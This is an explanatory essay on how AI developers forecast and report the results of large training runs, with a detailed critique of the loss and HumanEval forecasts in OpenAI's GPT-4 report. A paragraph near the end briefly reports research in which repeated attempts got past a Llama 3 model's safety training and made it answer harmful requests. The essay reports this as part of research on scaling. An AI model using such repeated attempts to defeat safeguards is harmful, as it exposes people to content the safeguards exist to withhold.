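# How AI developers report forecasts of their own large training runs

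## How a large training run is forecast, and what a fair test requires

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The biggest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers first train much smaller models in the same way, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend to the run they are planning. Some developers then publish the forecast beside the result, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023 and Meta did for Llama 3 in 2024. A close match is evidence that the developer understood its own training process. The strength of that evidence depends on when the developer made the forecast, what the forecast was based on, and whether the developer made others that it did not publish.

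### Why developers forecast

Developers can find good hyperparameters for a small model by trial and error. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model) and the number of examples per step. This search is not feasible at the largest scale, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives as the main reason for building a training system that behaves predictably across scales. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), if data grows in step with model size, one run of a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

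A forecast also helps the developer notice faults, because a large run that comes out clearly worse than expected may mean that something in the code or the data is broken. OpenAI argues that having some idea of a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment, which gives outsiders a stake in whether such forecasts are accurate.

### From small runs to a forecast of loss

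Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers usually approximate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss is the average penalty a model receives for its predictions of the next token. The penalty is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that came next, so lower loss is better. Even a perfect model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, because many sentences could continue in several ways. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that the model answers correctly.

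To forecast loss, a developer trains a series of small models with the same method but different amounts of compute, and records each model's final loss on text kept out of training. It then fits a scaling law to these results, usually of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, which OpenAI used for GPT-4. Here C is compute, c is the irreducible loss, and aC^b is the part of the loss that shrinks as compute grows, because b is negative. The developer chooses a, b and c to bring the curve as close as possible to the measured losses, puts the planned run's compute into the formula to predict its final loss, and compares the prediction with the actual loss when the run ends.

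As an invented example, suppose the true law is L = 1.0 + 0.5·C^(-0.1), where L is the loss and C is compute as a fraction of the large run's.

| Compute (large run = 1) | Reducible part | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| 0.00001 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 0.0001 | 1.26 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the reducible part. A developer who fits the right formula to only the three small runs recovers the law and forecasts 1.50 for the large run. The extrapolation ratio, which is the compute of the forecast run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, is 10,000.

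The forecast depends heavily on the constant c, the irreducible loss. Without it, a power law drawn through the smallest and largest of the three small runs gives a forecast of 1.28, well below the true value. But c is also the hardest number to estimate, because the losses of the small runs are all far above it. If the middle run's loss is 0.01 too high, an error of 0.4 percent, the curve through the three points gives a c of 0.51 instead of the true 1.0, and the forecast drops to 1.37. If that loss is 0.01 too low, c becomes 1.30 and the forecast rises to 1.61.

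More runs reduce this effect but do not eliminate it. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs, for models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely from sample to sample. Tuning made an even bigger difference in their experiments. When they tried only 4 or 16 hyperparameter configurations at each size, they found no usable scaling law. With 64, a law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate one required 256. Their well-tuned laws held over about one order of magnitude. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extrapolated. A forecast that succeeds at a ratio of 10,000 is therefore an achievement, provided the test was fair.

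*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example with real models. It fits a law to five small models, the largest with 411 million parameters, and extrapolates to the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The paper reports that the five small runs together used about 300 times less compute than the large one. The largest of the five alone used about 370 times less, calculated with C = 6ND. The difference is harmless here, but only because the paper gives the size of every run, so a reader can work out both ratios.

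### From loss to accuracy

Loss is convenient to forecast, but few users of a model care about it. To forecast a benchmark score, developers often work in two steps. They first fit a curve that predicts the log-likelihood of the correct answers from compute. This log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the questions. They then fit a second curve, commonly S-shaped, that predicts accuracy from the log-likelihood, using models for which they know both. Together, the two curves predict accuracy from compute. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3.

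Predicting log-likelihood first is useful because a model can improve without its accuracy changing. On a question with four options, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 10 percent and one wrong answer 40 percent. A somewhat larger model might raise the right answer to 20 percent while that wrong answer stays at 40 percent. The log-likelihood of the right answer has improved a lot, but both models score zero on the question.

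The same feature makes accuracy harder to forecast than loss. Models that guess score about 25 percent on four-option questions, and no model can score above 100, so the curve is flat at both ends and steep somewhere between. If every small model is on the lower flat stretch, their scores give little information about where the rise begins. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) points out that small models can have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves no trend to fit. Errors also accumulate, because a mistake in the forecast log-likelihood carries through the second curve into the accuracy forecast, and it has the largest effect where that curve is steep.

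Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the middle step because of this last problem. They rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero, fit its logarithm directly to compute, and leave out small runs that score within 5 percentage points of chance. The average error on larger held-out models was about 2 points across twelve benchmarks, but 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems. Those models had at most 6.7 times the compute of the fitted range, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work for a thousandfold jump.

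How well loss tracks ability also matters. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text and found that this ranking correlated only weakly with the models' ranking on reasoning benchmarks (0.36, where 1 would be perfect). Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the training data stay the same. I see no contradiction between the two, since the 18 models differed in their data and in their later training. A developer who extrapolates within one family, on one dataset, can rely on loss more than someone comparing models across companies.

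Even then, scores on a single benchmark may be hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted the benchmarks of an earlier study by the shape of their trends. They found that some scores improved smoothly, while others were noisy, showed no trend, fell as models improved, rose and fell, or jumped suddenly. Average error across benchmarks is easier to forecast. Gadre and colleagues forecast it over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 20 times less compute, though they had to include a larger model in the fit than they had needed for loss. They warn that individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

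### Choices made before the outcome and after it

A developer has to choose which runs to fit, which formula to use, and which held-out text and benchmarks to test on. Three terms help describe how these choices can go wrong and what can be done about it.

Selective disclosure means publishing only part of the information needed to check a forecast. For example, a developer might publish the fitted curve and the final loss but withhold the compute used for the small runs. The published information may be accurate, but nobody else can redo the fit.

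Post-selection means choosing which forecasts, benchmarks or fits to present after the outcome is known. Suppose a developer forecasts ten benchmarks, comes close on four, misses badly on six, and publishes only the four. The published numbers are all correct, but they make the method look more accurate than it is. A researcher can also mislead readers by evaluating a model on several measures and publishing only the most favorable result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how far social media posts spread. The model was nearly 100 percent accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts, mostly because so few posts do, but it explained only about 35 percent of the variation in the number of re-posts.

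Pre-registration means recording a forecast before the outcome is known, in a form whose date others can confirm. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in an open suite called Delphi, reports that a pre-registered forecast made with 300 times less compute than the suite's largest run came within 0.2 percent of that run's final loss. Hofman and colleagues note that the usual registries let researchers keep a time-stamped plan private until they choose to release it. A developer could therefore register many forecasts and reveal only the ones that came true, which a public record would prevent.

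How much harm a choice can do therefore depends on when the developer makes it. Suppose a developer restricts its forecast to easier coding problems because its small models never solve the hard ones. If it does so before the large run, the forecast no longer covers hard problems, but the test of what remains is unbiased. If it does so afterwards, the same restriction may have removed problems that the forecast got wrong. Gadre and colleagues used a rule that depends only on small models. Out of 46 tasks, they kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Someone who had already seen the large models' scores could still choose a threshold of 10 points over one of 5 because it made the forecast look more accurate, and only a dated record can rule that out.

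Late changes are sometimes legitimate, for instance when a scoring script turns out to be faulty. Hofman and colleagues' two-stage template allows for them. Researchers write down the question, data, filters, measure of success and baselines before any modelling. Before the final test, they record the finished model and declare every change to the first document. For a training run, the first stage would come before the small runs, and the second after the fit but before the large run. Hofman and colleagues tried the template with six doctoral students in machine learning. Asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that would have spoiled the estimate unless they were fully reported, so good intentions offer little protection.

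### What a fair test needs

An outsider who wants to judge a published forecast needs six things.

- A dated forecast, with the date open to confirmation by others and earlier than any result from the large run that could have influenced it.
- The fitted runs, with the size, data and final loss of each, including any that the developer dropped. Gadre and colleagues removed a band of small runs that did better than the trend, and said so.
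- The fitting rule: the formula, the procedure that chose its constants, and the constants without rounding. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that rounding alone had substantially biased the predictions of one influential law.
- The compute of every run, including the large one, and the method of counting it. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 15 papers did not explain how they counted compute or parameters.
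- The full set of targets, meaning every loss and every benchmark that the developer forecast, whether or not the forecast succeeded.
- A numerical error for each target, since a dot that touches a line on a chart can hide a sizeable miss.

Academic papers often omit items on this list too. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted their curves and 17 supplied the measured scores or the trained models.

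The usual measure of error for a loss forecast is the absolute relative error, which is the gap between forecast and result divided by the result. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models and concluded that 4 percent is about the best one can typically expect, partly because restarting a run from a different random state can shift the loss by up to 3.5 percent. The Delphi result shows that a forecast within one controlled family can be much more accurate. But a small percentage error can make a forecast look better than it is. In the invented example above, a miss of 0.05 is 3.3 percent of the final loss of 1.50 but 10 percent of the reducible part, which is the only part that training could have changed. A naive forecast is a useful comparison. In the study by Choshen and colleagues,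 assuming that the large model would do no better than the small ones gave an average error of 18 percent.

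## GPT-4: the forecast of final loss

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report. A short section of the report covers two forecasts, one of the model's final loss and one of its performance on HumanEval, a public set of coding problems.

OpenAI fitted a scaling law, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI wanted to check that its training system worked equally well at every scale. It states that it made the prediction "shortly after the run started, without use of any partial results", and that the fitted law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

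The small models used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4". This could mean that no run used less than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That reading is implausible, because the compute axis of the accompanying chart goes down to one ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI wrote on the model's launch page that the small models used "10,000x less compute". The extrapolation ratio was therefore about 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, compared with about one order of magnitude for the well-tuned laws of Lourie and colleagues.

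OpenAI's statement is the only evidence outsiders have that the forecast was made "without use of any partial results". This matters because even the first part of a training run gives the developer some information about the final loss. OpenAI gave no date for the forecast or for the start of the run. Training ended in August 2022, according to an OpenAI video cited in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. That was about seven months before the first public mention of the forecast. In the report, OpenAI also pledged to register later forecasts before training begins, which would partly address the lack of evidence about timing.

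According to the launch page, OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 about a year earlier as a "test run" of its rebuilt system, then fixed some bugs. OpenAI calls GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI made a forecast for GPT-3.5 that failed or made none.

### What the chart contains

The evidence for the forecast is a single chart titled "OpenAI codebase next word prediction". The vertical axis is loss in bits per word, from 1 to 6. A loss of 6 bits means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words. At 1.2 bits, roughly where the LessWrong author places GPT-4, the equivalent number is 2.3. The horizontal axis is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, from 10^-10 to 1, and each labelled step is a factor of 100. The chart shows points for the small models,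 a dotted line fitted only to those points, and a separate point for GPT-4.

OpenAI explains in the caption that it chose loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures, and the codebase because it is large, convenient and absent from the training set. That absence matters because a model's loss will be too low on text it has already seen, and public text easily ends up in training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been mixed into GPT-4's training set, so it dropped that benchmark from its results. Using private code reduces this risk but prevents anyone else from repeating the measurement.

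A reader can judge the forecast's accuracy only roughly by eye. If the radius of GPT-4's point is 1 percent of the height of the axis, the point covers 0.05 bits on either side of its center. That is about 4 percent of a loss of 1.2 bits, which is as much as the typical best error that Choshen and colleagues found. A forecast with an ordinary error could therefore look much the same as one with a tenth of that error. Software that recovers coordinates from the file might give a more precise estimate, but the estimate would still come from a drawing.

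### What normalization hides

OpenAI labelled the compute axis, but it divided every value by GPT-4's own compute. Let K be GPT-4's compute in FLOP, which is secret, and let x be a run's compute as a fraction of K, so that C = Kx. Substituting this into the scaling law gives

L = a(Kx)^b + c = (aK^b)x^b + c.

The new formula has the same form as the old one, with the same exponent b and irreducible loss c, but its first constant is aK^b instead of a. A reader can estimate aK^b from the chart but cannot determine a or K separately, because for every possible value of the secret K, some value of a produces exactly the same curve.

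This does not affect the test of the forecast. At x = 1 the formula gives aK^b + c, the predicted loss of GPT-4, and a fit to the same points gives the same prediction whether compute is in FLOP or in fractions. A reader can therefore refit the curve from the chart, as accurately as the points can be read off it. The reader can also see how quickly returns diminish, because the share of the reducible loss that a tenfold increase in compute removes depends only on b.

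The reader cannot apply the curve to another model without knowing GPT-4's training compute, which the chart does not give. Suppose the chart had given the invented law, L = 1.0 + 0.5x^(-0.1), where x is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and another developer wanted to predict the loss of a run of 10^24 FLOP. If GPT-4 took 10^25 FLOP, x is 0.1 and the predicted loss is 1.63. If GPT-4 took four times as much, x is 0.025 and the predicted loss rises to 1.72.

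Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute can partly undo the normalization. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP based on the hardware and the length of training, and labels this figure "low-precision". If it is right, a run with 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute took about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, by the approximation C = 6ND.

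But even with an exact value of K, other companies could not use the curve. It describes models that OpenAI trained with an undisclosed method on undisclosed data, so there is no reason to expect another company's models to follow it. The company also could not check whether they did, because it would need OpenAI's codebase to measure the loss.

### What else is missing

The report falls short on each of the six things that an outsider needs in order to judge a forecast.

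| Needed | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated forecast | "Shortly after the run started" | The date, and any public record of it |
| Fitted runs | Points on a chart | Model sizes, training data, exact losses, and whether OpenAI dropped any runs |
| Fitting rule | The formula | The values of a, b and c, and the procedure that chose them |
| Compute | Fractions of GPT-4's compute | Totals in FLOP, and the method of counting |
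| Full set of targets | Loss on one codebase | The codebase itself, and whether OpenAI also forecast loss on other text |
| Numerical error | The words "high accuracy" | A number |

GPT-4 is a general model that OpenAI trained on far more than code, so a forecast of its loss on ordinary prose would have been just as natural. Because OpenAI does not mention one, readers cannot tell whether it forecast only the loss on code or made several forecasts and reported the most accurate.

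### Competition and safety as reasons

OpenAI withholds details of the model's architecture, including its size, as well as the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It says it plans to share further technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these two concerns against the scientific value of transparency. It does not say whether those details would include the small runs behind the forecast.

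Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune magazine that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). He presented safety mainly as a reason for secrecy in the future, when models would be more capable and more easily harmful.

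Competition is a plausible reason for most of the omissions. A rival who knew GPT-4's size, data and compute would have a better idea of how to build a similar model and what it would cost. Competition could also explain the normalized compute axis, which hides the scale of the run but still shows the trend. The safety argument covers the same omissions, since details that help a rival copy the model could also help someone more likely to misuse it.

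Neither reason justifies withholding the numerical error. If OpenAI had written that the forecast missed by half a percent, rivals would have learned nothing about how to train a model, especially since the loss was measured on code they do not have. Nor would they have learned this from the normalized fitted constants, which anyone can already estimate from the chart. The date of the forecast might have been sensitive in 2022, because it would have revealed that a large run was under way, but not once OpenAI had announced the finished model. OpenAI could also have placed a time-stamped copy of the forecast in a private registry of the kind Hofman and colleagues describe, and made it public in March 2023.

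OpenAI may have left out the number for the forecast error because it thought a chart was enough in a report mostly about what GPT-4 can do. The omission is therefore not evidence of a large error, but it does mean that "high accuracy" is only OpenAI's own description of the forecast.

### An outsider's reconstruction

At least one person outside OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4 from public information. *GPT-4 Predictions*, which appeared on LessWrong in February 2023, came out a month before the release. Training was long over by then, but the results were not public. The post sets out a chain of four estimates:

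1. The author guessed that OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 chips for one to six months, which gave a median of 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. From this figure, and from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, the author settled on 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens.
3. A scaling law that the AI company DeepMind had published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla turned these numbers into a loss of 1.87.
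4. A straight line through the losses and scores of five earlier models turned that loss into a score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

After the release, the author compared the forecast with what had become known.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later value | Source of the later value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.63 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 | An estimate by Epoch AI |
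| Parameters | 175 billion | 300 to 500 billion | The author's inference |
| Loss | 1.87 | 1.85 | The author's inference |
| MMLU accuracy | 79.4% | 86.4% | OpenAI's report |

Only the last row compares the forecast with a number OpenAI published. The inferred size is very uncertain, and the post's summary table widens the range to 1,000 billion parameters.

The close match on loss is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison could hardly have failed. To infer GPT-4's loss, the author used the same five earlier models and fitted a line in the opposite direction, from MMLU score to loss. Repeating that fit gives a loss of 1.85 for GPT-4's actual score of 86.4 percent, 1.93 for Chinchilla's score of 67.6 percent, and 1.79 for a perfect score. Any score in that range would have put the inferred loss within 5 percent of the forecast.

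*Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* also tries to check the forecast loss of 1.87 against OpenAI's chart, but it makes a conversion error. The chart gives loss in bits, which use the logarithm to base 2, while DeepMind's law uses nats, which are based on the natural logarithm. One bit is 0.69 nats, so a loss of 1.2 bits is about 0.83 nats. The retrospective divides by 0.69 instead of multiplying and gets 1.73, which looks plausible next to the forecast. The correct value is less than half of 1.69, the irreducible loss in DeepMind's law, but GPT-4 did not break a theoretical limit, because the two losses measure different things. DeepMind's law applies to loss per token on its general text, whereas OpenAI measured loss per word on its own code, and the caption does not define a word. No public formula converts between the two measures, so the only loss that OpenAI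 published for GPT-4 can't be used to check the outsider's forecast.

The MMLU forecast, by contrast, had a clear result. It was 7 percentage points too low, though closer than a naive guess that GPT-4 would match the previous record of 75.2 percent. The author calculated a relative error of 8.1 percent and called the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that the forecast overstated the number of errors by about half, since it implied wrong answers on 20.6 percent of the questions and GPT-4 got only 13.6 percent wrong. The commenter has the better argument, because relative error in accuracy shrinks as scores approach 100 percent, even when the forecast of the remaining mistakes is poor.

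The retrospective quotes the forecast as 79.4 percent, but the original post now gives 78.9 percent, and neither post explains the difference. The half-point gap doesn't affect the verdict, but it shows how easily the record of a forecast can change when its author can edit it.

The outside forecaster believed that OpenAI's own predictions were probably more accurate because the company had full information about its models, and that seems likely. But the forecaster published a method, intermediate values and a numerical forecast before the result was known, so readers could find the mistakes and argue about their size. They could not trace the 7-point miss to its cause without the numbers that OpenAI withheld. The compute estimate was apparently too low by a factor of four, but the model size, DeepMind's law or the straight line relating loss to accuracy may also have been at fault.

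## GPT-4: the forecast of coding performance

OpenAI's second forecast was about writing code that works, which is closer to what users want from a model. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a public benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test in a hidden set.

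A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a coding problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed.

### The fitted relation

OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed a power law:

-E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(-k)

Here C is training compute, P is a set of problems, E_P means the average over that set, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is the average of the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, with the sign reversed. As with loss, lower values are better, and a model that solves every problem on every attempt scores zero.

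OpenAI fitted the law to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, so the extrapolation ratio was about 1,000, a tenth of the ratio in the loss forecast. The chart's compute axis, again normalized to GPT-4, starts at one millionth, while the loss chart's starts at one ten-billionth. This is probably because very small models have a measurable loss but solve almost no coding problems.

To illustrate the forecast with invented numbers, suppose α is 0.5, k is 0.15, and compute is measured as a fraction of the large run's compute.

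| Compute (large run = 1) | Negative mean log pass rate | Equivalent pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 3.97 | 1.9% |
| 0.00001 | 2.81 | 6.0% |
| 0.0001 | 1.99 | 13.7% |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 24.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60.7% |

The last column gives the pass rate that would produce the value in the middle column if every problem had the same pass rate. A developer who knows only the first four rows can recover α and k and use them to forecast the fifth.

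This law has two constants instead of three, because OpenAI left out the irreducible term that it used for loss. This makes the extrapolation less sensitive to errors in the measured values. If the value at 0.001 is 5 percent too high, a line through the first and fourth rows forecasts 0.55 instead of 0.50, or a pass rate of 58 percent instead of 61. Leaving out the term also means assuming that enough compute would bring the pass rate on every problem to 100 percent.

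The law also describes only averages. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse as models grow.

### From 164 problems to 23

OpenAI did not show a forecast for the whole benchmark. It narrowed the set in four steps.

1. It restricted the problems and the models so that every model solved every problem at least once, "given some large sample budget". It does not give the size of that budget or the number of problems it dropped.
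2. It left out the 15 hardest problems, which leaves 149. These may be the same problems that the first rule removed, but the report does not make this clear.
3. It sorted the remaining problems into six buckets by difficulty, based on the performance of smaller models.
4. It plotted the results for one bucket, the third easiest.

Six equal buckets would hold about 25 problems each, or 15 percent of the benchmark. The chart is titled "Capability prediction on 23 coding problems", so the true share is 14 percent. Either the buckets were slightly unequal or the first rule removed another problem or two.

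OpenAI says it registered its predictions "before training completed, using only information available prior to training". The predictions it describes cover all six buckets, so the buckets probably existed when it registered the predictions. OpenAI sorted the problems using smaller models, so GPT-4's results could not have influenced the sorting. The report does not explain how OpenAI ranked the 15 hardest problems or why it chose that number, though the same smaller models would have been the obvious basis for the ranking.

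The first rule might even have depended on GPT-4's results, because it requires every model to solve every problem and the report does not say whether "every model" includes GPT-4. If GPT-4 had failed all its attempts at one of the plotted problems, its average could not have appeared on the chart, and OpenAI would have had to drop the problem or change the metric. This probably did not happen, since the problems were fairly easy, but publishing the rule beforehand would have removed the doubt.

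The report does not say when or why OpenAI chose to display the third-easiest bucket. It describes the displayed problems as ones for which OpenAI could accurately estimate the logarithm of the pass rate for several smaller models. That explains why OpenAI didn't choose a hard bucket, but not why it passed over the two easier ones, including the one where the forecast missed. Small models succeed more often on those two, so the estimates should be even more accurate.

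OpenAI also writes that, apart from that miss, its predictions for the other buckets performed "almost as well". Taken literally, this means the chart shows the most accurate of the six forecasts rather than a typical one. Short reports often show the best example, and OpenAI disclosed that the other forecasts existed.

### Why the hardest problems had to go

The first exclusion prevents a single problem with a pass rate near zero from dominating the average, because the logarithm of the pass rate approaches minus infinity as the rate approaches zero.

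| Pass rate | Negative log (natural) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0 | Infinite |

Such low rates are also hard to measure. If a model's true pass rate is 0.001, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail, which gives a measured rate of zero and makes the average infinite. A common fix is to add half a success and one attempt to each problem's totals. An unsolved problem then contributes 7.6 to the sum after 1,000 attempts and 9.9 after 10,000, so the result depends on how many attempts the developer made.

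Dropping unsolved problems avoids the infinity but introduces a smaller bias. Suppose a small model has a true pass rate of 0.0005 on each of many hard problems and gets 1,000 attempts at each. It will solve about 39 percent of them at least once, and its average measured pass rate on those will be about 0.0013, two and a half times the true rate. Because the remaining problems are the ones on which the small model was lucky, small models look better than they are and improvement with compute looks slower. More attempts per problem reduce this bias, which should hardly matter for a fairly easy bucket.

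There is a more general way to see why the hard problems are out of reach. For a pass rate p, the negative logarithm is the sum of an infinite series:

-log p = (1-p) + (1-p)²/2 + (1-p)³/3 + ...

Each power is the probability that a certain number of attempts all fail. With 16 attempts at a problem, a developer can directly estimate only the first 16 terms. Those terms make up more than 99.9 percent of the total when p is 0.3, but about half when p is 0.001.

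Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a related result for problems drawn at random from a larger pool. If a developer makes n attempts at each problem, the success counts determine the average chance that every attempt fails for up to n attempts, but generally not for more than n, however many problems the developer adds. To test how much this matters, they used public records of 10,000 attempts per problem and asked what someone with only 16 attempts per problem could have concluded about the chance of still failing after 1,000. For one model on competition mathematics, the highest and lowest answers compatible with the data differed by a factor of more than 2,600. In another of their four cases the factor was only 1.5, so the uncertainty depends heavily on the mix of problems.

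In the same records, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 of the 140 problems from CodeContests, a harder benchmark of programming-competition tasks. OpenAI's rule would exclude at least those 87 problems, or 62 percent of the set, and more if the fit included smaller models. The rule kept most HumanEval problems because they were easier.

This limits the method's usefulness for safety, one of OpenAI's stated reasons for forecasting capabilities. The rule excludes the tasks a developer would most like a warning about, which are those that none of its small models can do and the large one will. OpenAI expects the power law to hold for every problem in the dataset, but it calls this a hypothesis, and the chart cannot test it on problems that the small models never solved.

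### Why the forecast does not give the headline score

OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on a subset of HumanEval, though its launch page says that it "successfully predicted the pass rate on a subset" of the benchmark. The average logarithm is a different quantity from the HumanEval score that OpenAI reports, which is 67.0 percent for GPT-4 and 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5.

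Even a perfect forecast of a model's mean log pass rate does not determine its average pass rate. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 0.9 on one problem and 0.1 on another, while a second model has a pass rate of 0.3 on both. Their average pass rates are 0.5 and 0.3, but their mean logarithms are equal. This is because averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which for the first model is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.3.

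The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so a forecast of the mean logarithm does give a lower bound on the average pass rate for the same problems. The upper bound is much less informative. With 23 problems and a geometric mean of 0.30, the average could be as high as 0.96 if the model almost always solved 22 problems and almost never solved the other one.

OpenAI's metric is also more sensitive than the headline score to progress on the harder problems in a bucket. Raising a pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the negative logarithm by 0.69, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.12. Both changes add the same amount to an average pass rate.

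Even with the right conversion, a reader would need forecasts for the rest of the benchmark. The 23 plotted problems account for 14 of the 100 possible points, and the 15 problems that OpenAI excluded account for another 9. OpenAI published no numerical forecast for any of the buckets, so readers can't calculate the 67.0 percent score from the chart.

OpenAI found that about 25 percent of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 65.58 percent on the problems without an overlap, so memorized solutions seem to explain little of its overall result. If the overlap was spread evenly, it affected about six of the 23 plotted problems, but OpenAI does not say which ones or whether the small models had seen the same text. The loss forecast used private code, so it did not have this weakness.

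### The miss on the easiest problems

GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI predicted on the easiest bucket. The report gives neither the size of the miss nor a cause.

One possible cause is the law's lack of an irreducible term. Suppose that on every problem a model fails 5 percent of its attempts for reasons that more compute would not fix, such as an ambiguous description or a faulty test. On an easy bucket with a forecast pass rate of 98 percent, the model would reach about 93 percent, and its negative mean logarithm would be more than three times the forecast. On a harder bucket with a forecast of 37 percent, it would reach about 35 percent, and its negative mean logarithm would be only about 5 percent above the forecast. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their own law with a ceiling below 100 percent to account for mislabelled and ambiguous questions. Without the data, it is impossible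 to say whether this is what happened with GPT-4.

The problem would be worse today, because most of HumanEval is as easy for some newer models as the easiest bucket was for GPT-4. CodeSOTA, a leaderboard site, lists several with scores between 94 and 97 percent.

### How a few hard problems shape an aggregate trend

Removing hard problems can also change the shape of the trend that remains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* for a different kind of scaling, where the same model gets more attempts at each problem. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls as a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

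They traced the power law to the spread of difficulty across problems. Suppose a model's average pass rate is 0.5 on each of two hypothetical benchmarks. Every problem in the first has a pass rate of 0.5, while pass rates in the second are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, all pass rates 0.5 | Unsolved, pass rates spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
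| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Practically none | 1% |

On the second benchmark, the model quickly solves the easy problems, leaving a shrinking group of very hard ones. These hard problems cause the many exponential curves to combine into one slow power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a power law with exponent b appears only when the density of problems near a pass rate of zero is proportional to the pass rate raised to the power b - 1, so the hardest problems determine the exponent.

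The same explanation covers an exception from an earlier study, which measured how often repeated attempts could get past a model's safety training and make it answer harmful requests. For a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, success rose faster than any power law allows. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible cases to slow the trend.

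These results show that the shape of an aggregate curve can depend as much on the mix of problems as on the model. They do not explain OpenAI's law, because they concern the number of attempts rather than training compute. OpenAI removed the hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty, so each group has a much narrower range of difficulty than the full benchmark. A power law that fits one group well might fit the full benchmark badly, or with a different exponent.

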